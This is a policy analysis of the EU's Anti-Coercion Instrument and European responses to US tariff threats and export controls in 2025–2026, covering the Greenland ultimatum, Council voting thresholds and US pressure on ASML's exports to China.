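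*Positioning the Anti-Coercion Instrument in the Greenland Crisis* (von Daniels, 2026) describes a second vote in which 15 governments would have to oppose a proposal to block it. That roughly fits the appeal committee, although the opponents would also need to represent 65% of the EU's population, but it does not fit the Council's finding of coercion, which always needs a qualified majority in favour. The Council's vote is therefore the main obstacle. Even if opponents fell short of the thresholds at the appeal stage, the Commission would probably hesitate to act against the United States, because under the regulation's preamble it should avoid going against any predominant position among the governments.

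The Commission must suspend its measures if the foreign country suspends its coercion, and end them if the two sides settle. It must also review the whole regulation by 27 December 2028 and consider how it fits with other EU laws such as the Blocking Statute.

### How long a response would take

The table below covers a case in which the United States threatens a tariff to make an EU government drop a law. In the fast column, the Commission and nearly all governments want to act, while in the slow column everyone uses the time normally allowed and the draft measures go to the appeal committee.

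| Invented schedule | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Commission examination | 3 weeks | 17 weeks |
| Council finding | 2 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Talks and choice of measures | 6 weeks | 26 weeks |
| Committee and any appeal | 2 weeks | 15 weeks |
| Delay before the measures apply | 2 weeks | 13 weeks |
| Total | 15 weeks | 81 weeks |

The procedure would take the EU about three and a half months at best and more than a year and a half (81 weeks) at worst. Von Daniels, a researcher at the German Institute for International and Security Affairs, assumed four to six months. Freshfields estimates ten months in *Greenland tariff threats* (2026) but expects that political will could shorten this considerably. Even the 81 weeks isn't a firm limit, because most of the deadlines are only normal or indicative, and there is no deadline for the Commission to open an examination.

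A US president can announce a tariff much faster than the EU can complete this procedure. In January 2026 Trump gave eight European countries about two weeks' notice of tariffs over Greenland. The regulation partly allows for this by letting the EU adopt measures in advance that take effect on the day a foreign country carries out its threat. That works if the threat has a distant deadline, or if the EU has already finished most of the procedure.

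### How a minority can block a finding

A qualified majority needs 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. For 2026, the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2025/2427* (2025) puts the population at 452,162,974 and the 65% threshold at 293,905,933. Four or more governments can therefore block a finding if they represent at least 158,257,042 people. An abstention has the same effect as a vote against.

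Suppose Germany and Italy fear for their exports, Ireland for its US investment, and Hungary sides with Washington.

| Government withholding support | Population | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 83,502,300 | 83,502,300 |
| Italy | 59,635,202 | 143,137,502 |
| Hungary | 9,539,502 | 152,677,004 |
| Ireland | 5,440,278 | 158,117,282 |
| Malta | 574,250 | 158,691,532 |

The first four countries fall short by 139,760 people, so with any fifth country, even Malta, they could block the finding against the votes of the other 22 governments. Small states can also block it by number alone. The 13 smallest have less than 10% of the EU's population, but without them only 14 governments remain, too few to adopt the finding.

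Coercion seldom hits many countries at once. *Putting a Price on Economic Coercion*, from the Global Trade Policy Observatory, counts 27 public episodes against EU states since 2016. The broadest directly affected seven governments, and 12 of the 27 member states do not appear in the data. A target therefore needs support from governments that have suffered little harm themselves but may suffer if the dispute escalates. The paper points out that these governments must vote on whether coercion has taken place before anyone has proposed a countermeasure, so fear of later retaliation can stop the EU from even making that finding. It proposes giving the decision to the Commission.

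### What the EU may do

The first annex to the regulation lists the permitted measures.

| Area | Measures against the coercing country |
|---|---|
| Tariffs | New or higher duties and other charges on imports or exports |
| Other trade in goods | Quotas, licences, bans, and limits on payment or transit |
| Public procurement | Excluding its goods, services or suppliers from tenders, or marking down their bids |
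| Services | Restrictions on trade in services |
| Investment | Restrictions on direct investment in the EU |
| Intellectual property | Restrictions on the protection or commercial use of its nationals' rights |
| Finance | Restrictions on banking, insurance and access to EU capital markets |
| Chemicals and food safety | Restrictions on selling goods that fall under EU rules in these areas |

The EU can use other laws at the same time, for example to limit access to its research funding. Its choice of measures is much wider than it was in the steel dispute, and closer to Brazil's in the cotton case.

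Restrictions on services matter most against the United States, which sells Europe more services than it buys from it. Many US companies serve European customers through subsidiaries in the EU, and EU law normally treats these subsidiaries as European. The regulation lets the Commission restrict them if leaving them out would make the measures easy to avoid.

The EU's response may not exceed the injury it suffers, considering how serious the coercion is and which rights it affects. The Commission must give priority to measures that are likely to end the coercion and do little harm to Europeans. A tariff on US motorcycles, for instance, is easier to justify than a ban on cloud services that European hospitals depend on. The EU also cannot use the instrument to override decisions based on scientific evidence, so it could not retaliate by declaring an approved US chemical dangerous.

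Measures can apply to a whole sector or to particular people and companies. To single out a company, the Commission must show a link to the foreign government, which exists in any of these situations:

- The government owns more than half of the company or otherwise controls it.
- The company enjoys special rights from the government in a market that the government restricts, or has its permission to distort competition.
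- The company acts on the government's behalf or at its instigation.

Before targeting an individual company, the Commission must tell it the reasons and let it respond. China's state-owned companies would meet the conditions for such targeting more easily than large US technology companies. A chief executive's friendship with the president would hardly be enough to meet them. The EU could still restrict a US technology company through a measure covering its whole sector.

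### Do secondary sanctions and export controls count?

The answer depends largely on whose decision Washington wants to change. When OFAC threatens the Frankfurt bank over the payment for pumps, it wants the bank to refuse the money and asks nothing of the German government. On a narrow reading, such a threat is not an attempt to get the EU or a member state to act. A broader reading would start from the EU's 2018 decision to keep trading with Iran, which US sanctions made largely ineffective. The Commission would then need evidence that Washington was trying to change European policy as well as company behaviour.

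The EU would have had a stronger case over INSTEX, because in 2019 the US Treasury threatened a company that European governments owned, which came close to directly threatening those governments over their own decision. The sanctions on the International Criminal Court fit the instrument less well, because the United States has demanded concessions from the Court, which is neither an EU body nor a member state. A threat to punish the EU for activating the Blocking Statute would be a much clearer case of coercion.

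The same test applies to export controls. *EU Anti-Coercion Trade Governance* (Wolf, 2026) counts export licences and bans among the usual tools of coercion and cites China's restrictions on rare earths. But a government can also restrict a technology simply to keep it from a rival. If a US rule stops a Dutch company from selling machines to China, the United States is not necessarily demanding anything of the Dutch government. It would be making a demand if it offered to lift the rule once the Netherlands adopted matching controls. The United States would say that it was protecting international peace and security. The regulation's preamble recognises this as a possible legitimate cause, so it would count in the United States' favour but would not exempt the measure.

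The instrument therefore covers the most openly political uses of US sanctions but probably not the routine ones, which cause most of the damage to European trade.

### Lawful countermeasures or a breach of WTO rules?

The EU would normally break WTO rules if it raised tariffs on US goods above the rates it has promised WTO members. To justify such tariffs, the regulation relies on the law of countermeasures, which allows a state to commit an otherwise unlawful act to induce another state to stop breaching international law. The EU may therefore set its own obligations aside only if the coercion itself breaches international law.

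According to the regulation's preamble, coercion is illegal when it is serious enough and aims at a decision that a state is free to make. The preamble cites a 1970 declaration of the UN General Assembly against using economic pressure to subordinate another state's sovereign rights. The principle has wide support, but states disagree about how much economic pressure it forbids. In 1986 the International Court of Justice declined to treat US economic measures against Nicaragua, including a trade embargo, as a breach of the customary rule against intervention. The EU can reasonably distinguish a tariff tied to a specific political demand from a general embargo, but it would be relying on its own view of unsettled law.

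Even if the coercion is illegal, a WTO panel might not accept this defence. WTO members have agreed to bring complaints about breaches of WTO rules to the WTO instead of judging them alone. The EU would argue that it was responding to a breach of other international law. In 2006, the Appellate Body rejected a related argument from Mexico, which had defended a tax on soft drinks as a way to make the United States meet its obligations under another trade agreement.

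The EU could block an adverse WTO ruling by appealing to the defunct Appellate Body, so the practical risk is smaller than the legal doubt suggests. But the EU has criticised the United States for doing this, and cautious governments could cite the doubt as a reason to vote no. Zurstrassen and Schaupp (2026) warn in *Europe needs new trade tools* against using WTO compatibility as an excuse for political reluctance, though they also think that openly breaking the rules would be politically damaging. The EU can avoid much of the problem by choosing restrictions in areas where it has made no binding commitments, such as some services and public contracts.

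### Can it deter without being used?

In its guidance, the Commission describes the instrument as most successful if the EU never needs it, the German Marshall Fund notes. This makes success hard to recognise, because a threat that a foreign government decides not to make leaves no record. The EU never used the instrument in its first two years, but Washington still made coercive threats, including over Greenland. The instrument did not deter all coercion, though it may have discouraged some or made the United States quicker to compromise.

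Proportionality limits what the EU can threaten. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a US tariff would injure the EU by €4 billion a year, so the EU could respond with measures costing the United States about €4 billion. If Washington sees a 25% chance that the Council will act, the expected cost is €1 billion, and it will go ahead if it values the political concession more than that. The EU can add political pressure by targeting goods from politically sensitive US states, as it did in the steel dispute, but the chance that it will act at all probably matters more. ECFR warned in 2021 that an instrument without credible countermeasures could carry more risks than benefits.

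Wolf points out that a coercing government may also accept damage to its own economy for political gain. He recommends targeting that government's weaknesses and coordinating with allies, which the regulation encourages. The German Marshall Fund doubts that proportionate measures would deter such a government, especially the United States, because Europe depends on its technology and financial markets.

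Von Daniels suggests that the EU might have had a stronger position against Washington if it had used the instrument earlier and shown that it could act quickly. Using it against a weaker opponent would prove that the procedure works, but not that governments would accept the risks of a fight with the United States. Opening an examination of a US measure would be better evidence that they would. The Commission can open one without a vote, and the German Marshall Fund thinks that doing so would by itself send a major political signal.

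## US tariff threats and the Anti-Coercion Instrument, 2025–2026

Washington gave the Commission several occasions in 2025 and 2026 to open an examination under the Anti-Coercion Instrument. There is no public sign that it opened one, and by early December 2026 the EU had apparently not triggered the instrument against the United States or any other country. In November, Zurstrassen and Schaupp were still asking whether governments could agree to deploy it. When Trump demanded Greenland in January 2026, the EU's prepared retaliation was a list of ordinary tariffs that its governments had approved six months earlier.

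### The 2025 tariffs and the July deal

On 2 April 2025 Trump announced "reciprocal tariffs" on most of the world's economies, including a 20% rate for the EU. He had already raised duties on steel, aluminium and cars. Jean (2025), in *Trump's Trade War*, describes the April tariffs as a profound break with decades of trade policy. A week after the announcement, following a sharp fall in US government bonds, Trump cut the new rate to 10% for every country except China for 90 days. In July he threatened the EU with a 30% tariff from 1 August.

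EU governments approved their retaliation on 24 July 2025, with only Hungary voting against. They used a trade law older than the Anti-Coercion Instrument, under which the Commission can act unless a qualified majority objects. The retaliation covered €93 billion of US goods a year, or about $109 billion. That was roughly 27 times the trade that WTO arbitrators had let the EU target in 2002 over a US tax subsidy for exporters.

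The duties never took effect. On 27 July 2025, Trump and the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, agreed in Scotland that the United States would charge 15% on most EU goods. This included cars, which had faced 27.5%, but steel and aluminium stayed at 50%. The EU promised to abolish its tariffs on US industrial goods. It also said it intended to buy $750 billion of US energy by the end of 2028 and that its companies would invest $600 billion in the United States. The energy pledge came to about $250 billion a year, roughly three times what the EU was buying. The Commission cannot order private companies to meet either figure, so these pledges may have cost the EU little. The 15% tariff was a real cost, but the EU accepted it without retaliating and suspended its list of retaliatory tariffs for six months, until early February 2026.

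France wanted the EU to prepare the Anti-Coercion Instrument, but Germany's carmakers wanted quick relief from tariffs, and many governments feared that Ukraine would lose American weapons and intelligence if a trade war broke out. The legal case for using the instrument was also weaker than it would later be over Greenland, because Trump's main complaint was about trade deficits in general.

US pressure continued after the deal. In December 2025 the Commission opened an antitrust inquiry into Google's AI search summaries, and the Trump administration briefly threatened to restrict large European companies' access to the US market. According to The Perspective's *Does Europe Always Chicken Out?* (2026), the administration named Spotify, SAP, DHL, Siemens and the French AI company Mistral as possible targets. The administration wanted to change a decision by a public authority, so this threat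 fits the EU's definition of coercion much better than most secondary sanctions do.

### The Greenland ultimatum

On 17 January 2026 Trump threatened an extra 10% tariff on goods from Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and the United Kingdom. The tariff would start on 1 February and rise to 25% in June unless they agreed to a US purchase of Greenland, a self-governing part of the Kingdom of Denmark. These countries had opposed his plans for the island and sent a military mission there, according to Argus Media. At the World Economic Forum in Davos on 21 January, Trump said that they could refuse, "and we will remember", Fortune (2026) reported.

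Trump's threat fit the EU's definition of economic coercion about as closely as any threat is likely to, because he tied a tariff to one particular act that Denmark was free to refuse. Winning enough votes for a finding of coercion would have been harder. Six of the eight threatened countries belong to the EU, and together they have about 43% of its population. If all six had voted yes, a qualified majority would have required nine more governments representing roughly 100 million people, which was feasible. If Germany had abstained, governments representing about 80% of the EU's population outside Germany would have had to vote yes.

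Germany was one of the doubtful votes. Chancellor Friedrich Merz said Europe wanted to "avoid escalation", according to DW. French President Emmanuel Macron reportedly asked the EU to activate the instrument, according to CBS 58's *The EU pushed back on Trump's latest tariff threats*. Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, called the tariffs a mistake but tried to mediate. Britain, which has no vote in the EU, ruled out retaliation for now. All eight governments signed a statement rejecting the threat, but it did not commit them to any penalty.

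The European Parliament responded more quickly by stopping work on the tariff cuts that the EU had promised in July, which it had not yet approved. This needed no vote by governments. Bernd Lange, who chairs the Parliament's trade committee, accused the United States of breaking the July deal by threatening new tariffs. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, replied that the EU had failed to carry out its side of the deal, CBS 58 reported.

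Trump withdrew the threat on the evening of his Davos speech. He said he and NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, had formed "the framework of a future deal" on Greenland. Germany's vice chancellor, Lars Klingbeil, said it was too early to conclude that the dispute was over, according to E&E News' *EU 'skeptical' after Trump's Greenland tariff threat reversal*.

### Why Trump backed down

Many officials in Brussels concluded that pushing back works, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *On Greenland, Europe stood up, Trump blinked* (2026). The timing partly supports this view. The suspension of the €93 billion list was about to expire, and the EU's duties would have started on 7 February unless the EU acted. EU leaders had also scheduled an emergency summit for 22 January, the day after Trump backed down. Washington had dropped its steel tariffs in 2003 and settled with Brazil in 2010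 just before similar deadlines.

The Anti-Coercion Instrument was a more distant threat than the tariff list, because even on the hypothetical fast schedule in the previous section, the EU could not have applied any measures until early May. If European threats influenced Trump, the tariff list probably mattered more than the instrument, although possible restrictions on US services may have worried American companies.

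Falling markets may also explain why Trump dropped his tariff threat over Greenland. He made the threat on a Saturday and US markets were closed that Monday for a holiday, so Tuesday 20 January was the first day American investors could react. They sold heavily, and he withdrew it the next day. US stocks then recovered more than half of the loss, according to WTOP's *Trump says a Greenland deal 'framework' is reached and cancels tariff threat*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed turmoil in Japanese government bonds for much of the selling, so the fall can't be attributed to the Greenland threat alone. The effect of the markets is also hard to separate from that of Europe's response, because investors feared a tariff war, which would require Europe to retaliate.

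Opposition in Congress seems less likely to have decided the matter. Two Republican senators, Thom Tillis and Lisa Murkowski, had joined a delegation to Copenhagen to reassure the Danes, and others criticised the tariffs. But Congress would have needed a two-thirds majority in each house to override a veto, and could hardly have done so before 1 February.

Trump said he dropped the tariff threat because of the arrangement with Rutte. Neither he nor the White House gave details, Argus Media reported, but he assigned Vice President JD Vance, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and the envoy Steve Witkoff to negotiate over placing part of a US missile defence system in Greenland. A 1951 treaty with Denmark already gave the United States wide military rights on the island. The arrangement may therefore have mainly let Trump retreat without admitting it, much as Reagan's 1982 agreement with the allies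 did.

Several kinds of evidence could settle more of this:

- The text of the arrangement and its earlier drafts would show whether Denmark or NATO had offered Trump anything substantial before 21 January.
- Internal US records, like the National Security Council minutes of November 1982, could show whether his advisers talked about the EU's deadline, the stock market or senators.
- Minute-by-minute prices could show whether markets fell further on news of European retaliation than on the original threat.

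Comparisons with 2025 favour the market explanation. In April 2025 Trump paused his tariffs after bonds fell. EU governments had approved a first set of retaliatory duties the same day, but Trump raised the tariff on China, which had retaliated most, instead of pausing it. In July 2025 markets were calm, and the EU had to accept a 15% tariff even though its €93 billion retaliation list was ready. European threats may therefore work best when investors are already nervous, partly because the threats make them more nervous. Two earlier episodes are too few to prove this, and the demand for Greenland also united European governments in a way that tariffs on cars had not.

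### The Supreme Court ruling and new threats

A month later the US Supreme Court limited Trump's tariffs more than any ally had. On 20 February 2026, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, it ruled six to three that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not authorise a president to impose tariffs. American importers and several US states had brought the challenge. Trump had used this 1977 law, which requires no investigation or hearing, to impose the reciprocal tariffs, and would probably have used it for the tariffs he threatened over Greenland. Most OFAC sanctions are based on the same law, but the ruling did not affect them, so it did not protect the Frankfurt bank or the pump manufacturer.

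Trump replaced the lost tariffs with a temporary global tariff under a different law, which allows at most 15% for 150 days unless Congress extends it. The EU carried out its side of the July deal. On 25 June, its governments adopted two regulations that cut tariffs on US goods but added safeguards, according to EUbusiness' *EU gives final approval to EU-US trade tariffs deal* (2026). The next day, Trump threatened a 100% tariff on EU countries planning new taxes on digital services, according to Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*. This threat also looks like coercion as the EU defines it, since it aimed to stop those governments from passing a specific kind of law.

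The United States applied more pressure during the summer, opening an investigation into what Germany pays for medicines. In July, as the temporary tariff was about to lapse, the EU was preparing to accept new US tariffs in its place, according to Euronews' *EU set to bow to fresh US tariffs after current regime lapses* (2026). In August, Washington complained about EU laws that require companies to check their supply chains for environmental damage and human rights abuses. The EU had already narrowed these laws under pressure from business, but the United States said the changes did not go far enough, according to Euronews' *EU pushes back as US revives trade pressure on bloc* (2026).

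On 25 November the US trade representative's office proposed longer-lasting tariffs on 14 economies, including the EU, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. It accused them of "structural excess capacity", meaning that subsidies keep their factories producing more than the market needs (Stan, 2026, *US proposes new tariffs on 14 partners, including China and the EU*). The EU's rate would be 15%, the same as the ceiling in the 2025 deal. The Commission denied that Europe was a source of such overcapacity, and Lange accused Trump of evading the Supreme Court's ruling (冯, 2026, *特朗普政府再挥舞301关税大棒*). The hearing is on 25 January 2027, so the tariffs may not take effect until February or March.

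Like the steel tariffs of 2002, the proposed tariffs would be hard to treat as coercion unless Washington tied them to a specific European decision. The Supreme Court has also slowed the president down considerably. In January 2026, Trump gave Europe two weeks, whereas the investigation behind the proposed tariffs took eight months, so the whole process will last about a year. That is within the range of the EU's own procedure.

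A tariff threat can succeed without being carried out. Yicai, the Chinese business outlet that published 冯's report, wrote in October that the EU was considering a tax on all large companies to avoid singling out American technology firms. If the EU chose this design to avoid the tariff Trump had threatened over digital taxes, he influenced European law while giving up almost nothing. On 1 December, Euronews' *Will the EU stand firm as US tariff tensions escalate?* (2026) still presented it as uncertain whether the EU would retaliate at all.

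### Tariffs on countries that buy Russian energy

Congress gave the president a new way to put tariffs on allies. The Lindsey O. Graham Sanctioning Russia and Iran Act, named after the senator who had promoted it until his death in July, passed the Senate by 86 votes to 11 on 7 August 2026. Senators rejected an amendment that would have removed its tariff powers, according to Roll Call's *Long-stalled Russia sanctions bill passed by Senate* (2026). The House passed the bill by 262 to 159 on 16 September, and Trump signed it two days later.

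The Russia sanctions act lets the president impose tariffs of up to 100% on goods from the five largest importers of Russian oil or natural gas, according to Xinhua's *Trump signs Russia sanctions bill into law* (2026). Hlaváček's *Europe and US Need a Plan for Economic Friendly Fire* (2026) explains that the Senate's version also covered the five countries that do most to help Russia evade sanctions. That version exempted gas buyers that bought less than 15% of Russia's gas exports and had taken "significant steps" to reduce their purchases. The president could also waive the tariffs in the national interest.

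These tariffs work like secondary sanctions, but they fall on a whole country, and customs officers collect them at the US border. A European bank doesn't have to decide whether to comply, and no blocking law could help an exporter whose goods have become twice as expensive for American buyers.

European countries are exposed because they have been buying Russian liquefied natural gas (LNG) at record levels, especially since the US and Israeli war on Iran disrupted other supplies. EU law already requires the remaining imports to end, on 1 January 2027 for long-term LNG contracts and about nine months later for pipeline contracts. This phase-out should count as a significant step, but the president would presumably decide whether it does. The exception also covers only gas. Few countries other than China, India and Turkey still buy much Russian crude oil, so a European country could rank among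 the top five buyers even with modest purchases.

Hlaváček sees a conflict with the Anti-Coercion Instrument, because Washington would judge whether an ally is doing enough to change its policy. He accepts that cutting off money for Russia's war is plainly a legitimate concern, but does not think this settles the matter. The case would be legally stronger than one against ordinary secondary sanctions but politically weaker, because many EU governments want the same purchases to stop and would be reluctant to risk a trade war for the few that still make them. The lopsided Senate vote also suggests that allies can rely less on Congress when it shares the president's aim.

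### Proposals for a faster response

EU leaders asked the Commission in June 2026 to make fuller use of its trade defences and to develop new ones, a mandate that the Berlin think tank GPPi (2026) called vague. In early October France and Germany sent the Commission a non-paper, an informal discussion document. They wanted a rapid-response measure against countries that use trade as a weapon, according to Atlantic Council's *A French-German non-paper could be a turning point in EU trade defense* (2026). EU leaders repeated their request later that month, and the Commission is expected to present a package before the end of the year.

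Germany's support is a notable change, but Germany appears to be worried mainly about China. *China to respond with strong policy toolbox if EU presses ahead* (2026), published in the Chinese state-run Global Times, cited reports that the joint paper would seek powers to shut China out of the EU market. Germany may still hesitate to confront Washington, on which it depends for defence, even if it will confront Beijing over subsidised machinery. Zurstrassen and Schaupp also expect that new instruments may not be ready until well into 2027.

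GTPO argues that the EU could get much of this rapid response by changing its existing instrument. It proposes letting the Commission make the finding of coercion. It also proposes requiring the Commission to open an examination when a foreign measure crosses published thresholds, similar to how dumping and subsidy investigations already work. Governments would keep control over countermeasures, the stage at which the economic costs begin.

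Another proposal is to share the costs of foreign retaliation. The Commission plans to present a "solidarity mechanism" in December for member states that face coercion or retaliation, and Wolf's study for the think tank cep also recommends compensating those hit hardest. For example, if US retaliation cost the EU €6 billion, a fund that repaid half of every country's loss would pay out €3 billion, and members would contribute roughly according to the size of their economies.

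| Invented figures, € billion | Germany | Ireland | Other members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss from US retaliation | 2.40 | 1.20 | 2.40 |
| Received from the fund | 1.20 | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| Paid into the fund | 0.72 | 0.09 | 2.19 |
| Final loss | 1.92 | 0.69 | 3.39 |

The fund would cut Ireland's loss by more than 40% but Germany's by only 20%, because Germany would have to finance so much of it. Cost-sharing would therefore do most to win over small countries with large US interests, and less to win over Germany, whose vote matters most. The other members would pay almost €1 billion more than they would without the fund. Bloomberg reported in July that the mechanism would need money while governments were already arguing over the EU's next long-term budget (cited in Chen 2026, *EU is reportedly developing 'solidarity instrument' amid trade differences with China*).

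### Political will or procedure?

Zurstrassen and Schaupp argue that the real constraint on the Anti-Coercion Instrument is political will. In a GTPO paper published three days earlier, Schaupp blamed the procedure, including the early vote on whether coercion has taken place. The two views are compatible if a better procedure would make reluctant governments easier to persuade, but they lead to different priorities. If political will is the only obstacle, time spent rewriting the regulation would be better spent building support for using the instrument.

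The events of 2025 support the political explanation. Almost every EU government approved the €93 billion list, under rules that made retaliation much easier to adopt than under the Anti-Coercion Instrument, but the EU still chose not to use the list. The Commission also needed no vote to open an examination of the Greenland or digital-tax threats.

The events of January 2026 partly support the opposing view. The EU's tariff list was credible because it would take effect on a fixed date unless someone stopped it. Merz could benefit from the threat without endorsing escalation. To support a threat under the Anti-Coercion Instrument, he would have had to vote for a finding against the United States. The Commission may also have not opened an examination because it expected to lose that vote.

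Procedure therefore matters mostly because it determines what happens when governments are undecided. Letting the Commission decide whether coercion has occurred would help only if the Commission were bolder than the governments, and the Commission negotiated the 2025 deal. Published indicators would help more because they would trigger an examination without a request from France or Germany. But changing the regulation requires the approval of Parliament and a qualified majority of governments, so some of the governments that hesitated over Greenland would first have to vote to give up part of their control.

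## US controls on chip tools and AI models, and how allies responded, 2018–2026

Washington has also pressured allies through export controls. Since 2018 it has used them, or the threat of them, to limit what the Dutch company ASML sells to China. In June 2026 it used one to cut Europeans off from two American AI models. European governments objected in both cases but had imposed no penalty by early December 2026.

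### How US rules reach a Dutch machine

ASML makes lithography machines, which use light to print circuits onto silicon wafers. It is the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest patterns. Manufacturers can produce fairly advanced chips with its older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, but they must repeat many steps, which makes mass production difficult.

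ASML is Dutch, but much of its technology comes from elsewhere. Casteels (2026), in *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control*, describes a network of thousands of suppliers. The German company Zeiss makes the optics, and an ASML division in San Diego, which grew out of the American firm Cymer, develops and builds the light source.

Washington can claim control over such a machine in two ways, one of which depends on how much of the machine's price comes from controlled US parts. Suppose ASML sells a DUV machine to a factory in Shanghai for €60 million, and controlled US parts make up €6 million of the price (both figures are invented). That is 10%, below the usual threshold of 25%, so ASML needs only a Dutch licence. If Washington lowers the threshold to zero, ASML also needs an American licence, even if the machine contains only one controlled US part.

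The Foreign Direct Product Rule instead depends on the technology used to make the machine, regardless of the value of its parts. It can apply even if the only US technology involved is in the plant that produced the machine. A bill now before Congress would also count the chips inside the machine. Almost every chip is designed or made with American software or equipment, so under the bill a machine that ASML built entirely from European and Japanese parts could still need a US licence because of the chips in its control system.

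If ASML shipped a covered machine with only a Dutch licence, the US Commerce Department could fine ASML and forbid American companies to supply it, much as the department cut off Dresser-France in 1982. Without light sources from San Diego, ASML could not finish machines for any customer, including in Taiwan and the United States. ASML therefore has to take US rules seriously even if it thinks Washington has no jurisdiction.

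### Dutch restrictions under US pressure

The Dutch government approved a licence in 2018 for ASML to export EUV technology to China. According to *Why ASML is the EU's most Important Bargaining Chip* (van der Lugt, 2024), US officials began lobbying against the licence the same year, and Pentagon officials met their Dutch counterparts at the Dutch embassy in Washington in late 2018 and January 2019. The Netherlands let the licence expire in June 2019, before ASML had shipped any EUV machines to China. Van der Lugt, a China researcher who used to advise the Dutch branch of Volt, told Innovation Origins that the two governments had agreed not to restrict exports of the older DUV machines.

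That understanding did not last. In October 2022 the United States restricted its own exports of advanced chip technology to China and pressed the Dutch to restrict DUV machines too, arguing that Chinese manufacturers could combine those machines with other tools to make advanced chips. Many of those other tools were American etching machines, which remove unwanted material from a wafer. According to van der Lugt, the first US controls left out the etching machines, and Washington added them only after Dutch companies complained. She also writes that the United States brought its support for Ukraine into the negotiations.

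In June 2023 the Netherlands announced restrictions on ASML's most advanced DUV machines. Four months later the United States went further on its own by cutting the share of US parts that brought certain lithography machines under its export controls from 25% to zero. This allowed it to control sales of an older model, the NXT:1980i, to a limited number of Chinese factories making advanced chips. Other Chinese factories could still order it. In September 2024 the Dutch government extended its own licence requirement to this model, so ASML again applied for licences from the Dutch government instead of the US government.

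The Dutch had their own security reasons for controlling these machines, and EUV technology was already on an international list of goods with military uses. But the United States moved first each time, and after October 2023 the Dutch also knew that the United States could impose a restriction they had declined to adopt.

### The MATCH Act

In April 2026 Republicans and Democrats introduced the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), which would turn this pressure into a legal deadline. The bill is meant to stop China from buying "chokepoint" equipment it cannot build itself from US allies. Its sponsors also want to close gaps between US and allied rules and create what they call a level playing field, according to Senator Pete Ricketts' *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (2026).

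The bill would impose two bans. The first would stop sales of listed tools to any buyer in China, except existing factories that foreign companies own and run. The list includes all immersion machines, which are the more advanced type of DUV tool, and other tools for which Chinese makers cannot yet meet at least 75% of demand at comparable quality. The second ban would apply to particular buyers, including Huawei and the chipmakers SMIC and Hua Hong. They could not buy anything that the United States can bring under its export rules, including equipment that other Chinese factories could still buy.

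Both bans also cover servicing, which the bill defines to include remote repairs, software updates and training. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) calls the servicing ban the critical part. Two Chinese memory-chip makers have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, so a ban on new sales would hurt them slowly. But without ASML's engineers, the share of usable chips from Chinese factories would start falling within 12 to 18 months.

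US officials would first have to seek matching controls from allies through diplomacy. After 150 days, they would have to certify either that an ally had adopted the controls or that diplomacy had failed and further delay would harm national security. In the second case, the Commerce Department would have to extend US rules to the ally's machines. It could lift those rules once the ally adopted equivalent controls, but it would have to restore them if the ally later weakened its own.

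The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) gives allies more time. The last two rows of the table assume that the bill becomes law on 31 December 2026.

| | Senate bill | House committee text |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to align | 150 days | 240 days |
| Possible extension | One, of up to 90 days | One, of up to 60 days |
| Treatment of licence applications | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial |
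| Expiry of the law | None | After five years |
| Deadline without extension | 30 May 2027 | 28 August 2027 |
| Deadline with full extension | 28 August 2027 | 27 October 2027 |

The short extension gives presidents much less freedom than the Helms-Burton Act, which let them keep renewing the suspension of lawsuits. A friendly administration would have to delay the certification or neglect to enforce the law.

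An amendment also softened the bill by dropping a blanket ban on cryogenic etching equipment, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*. US companies lead the world in etching, so the change may strengthen Dutch suspicions, dating to 2022, that ASML is bearing more than its share of the cost.

The bill is close to becoming law. Congressional leaders are trying to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that his was the last approval the plan's supporters needed. As of 7 December, Congress planned to hold the final vote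 later that month, before Republicans lose their majorities in January. The final wording could still change the deadlines.

### The Dutch response

The Dutch government first tried to persuade Congress that it was already a reliable partner. In June 2026 it joined Pax Silica, a US-led group that coordinates supply chains for chips and AI. The same month, its ministers made their second visit to Washington in a short period to discuss the bill, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). In early July Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told ASML's executives that the US government believed one of the company's EUV machines might have reached China. ASML denied this and said it could account for every machine through remote monitoring, Casteels reports.

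In November the Dutch openly rejected the bill. The foreign ministry called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). On 26 November the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that the bill might end ASML's business in China (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*).

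Sjoerdsma said he was working with the European Commission, Germany and France to stop the bill. If it passed, the Netherlands would ask Washington not to enforce it and would work with the EU to limit the damage and consider countermeasures. These remarks, first reported by Reuters, appear in Ma (2026), *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*, an article in the Chinese state-run Global Times. He also complained that the United States still lets its own companies sell some advanced AI chips to China. That complaint may become weaker, because another measure planned for the defence bill would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months.

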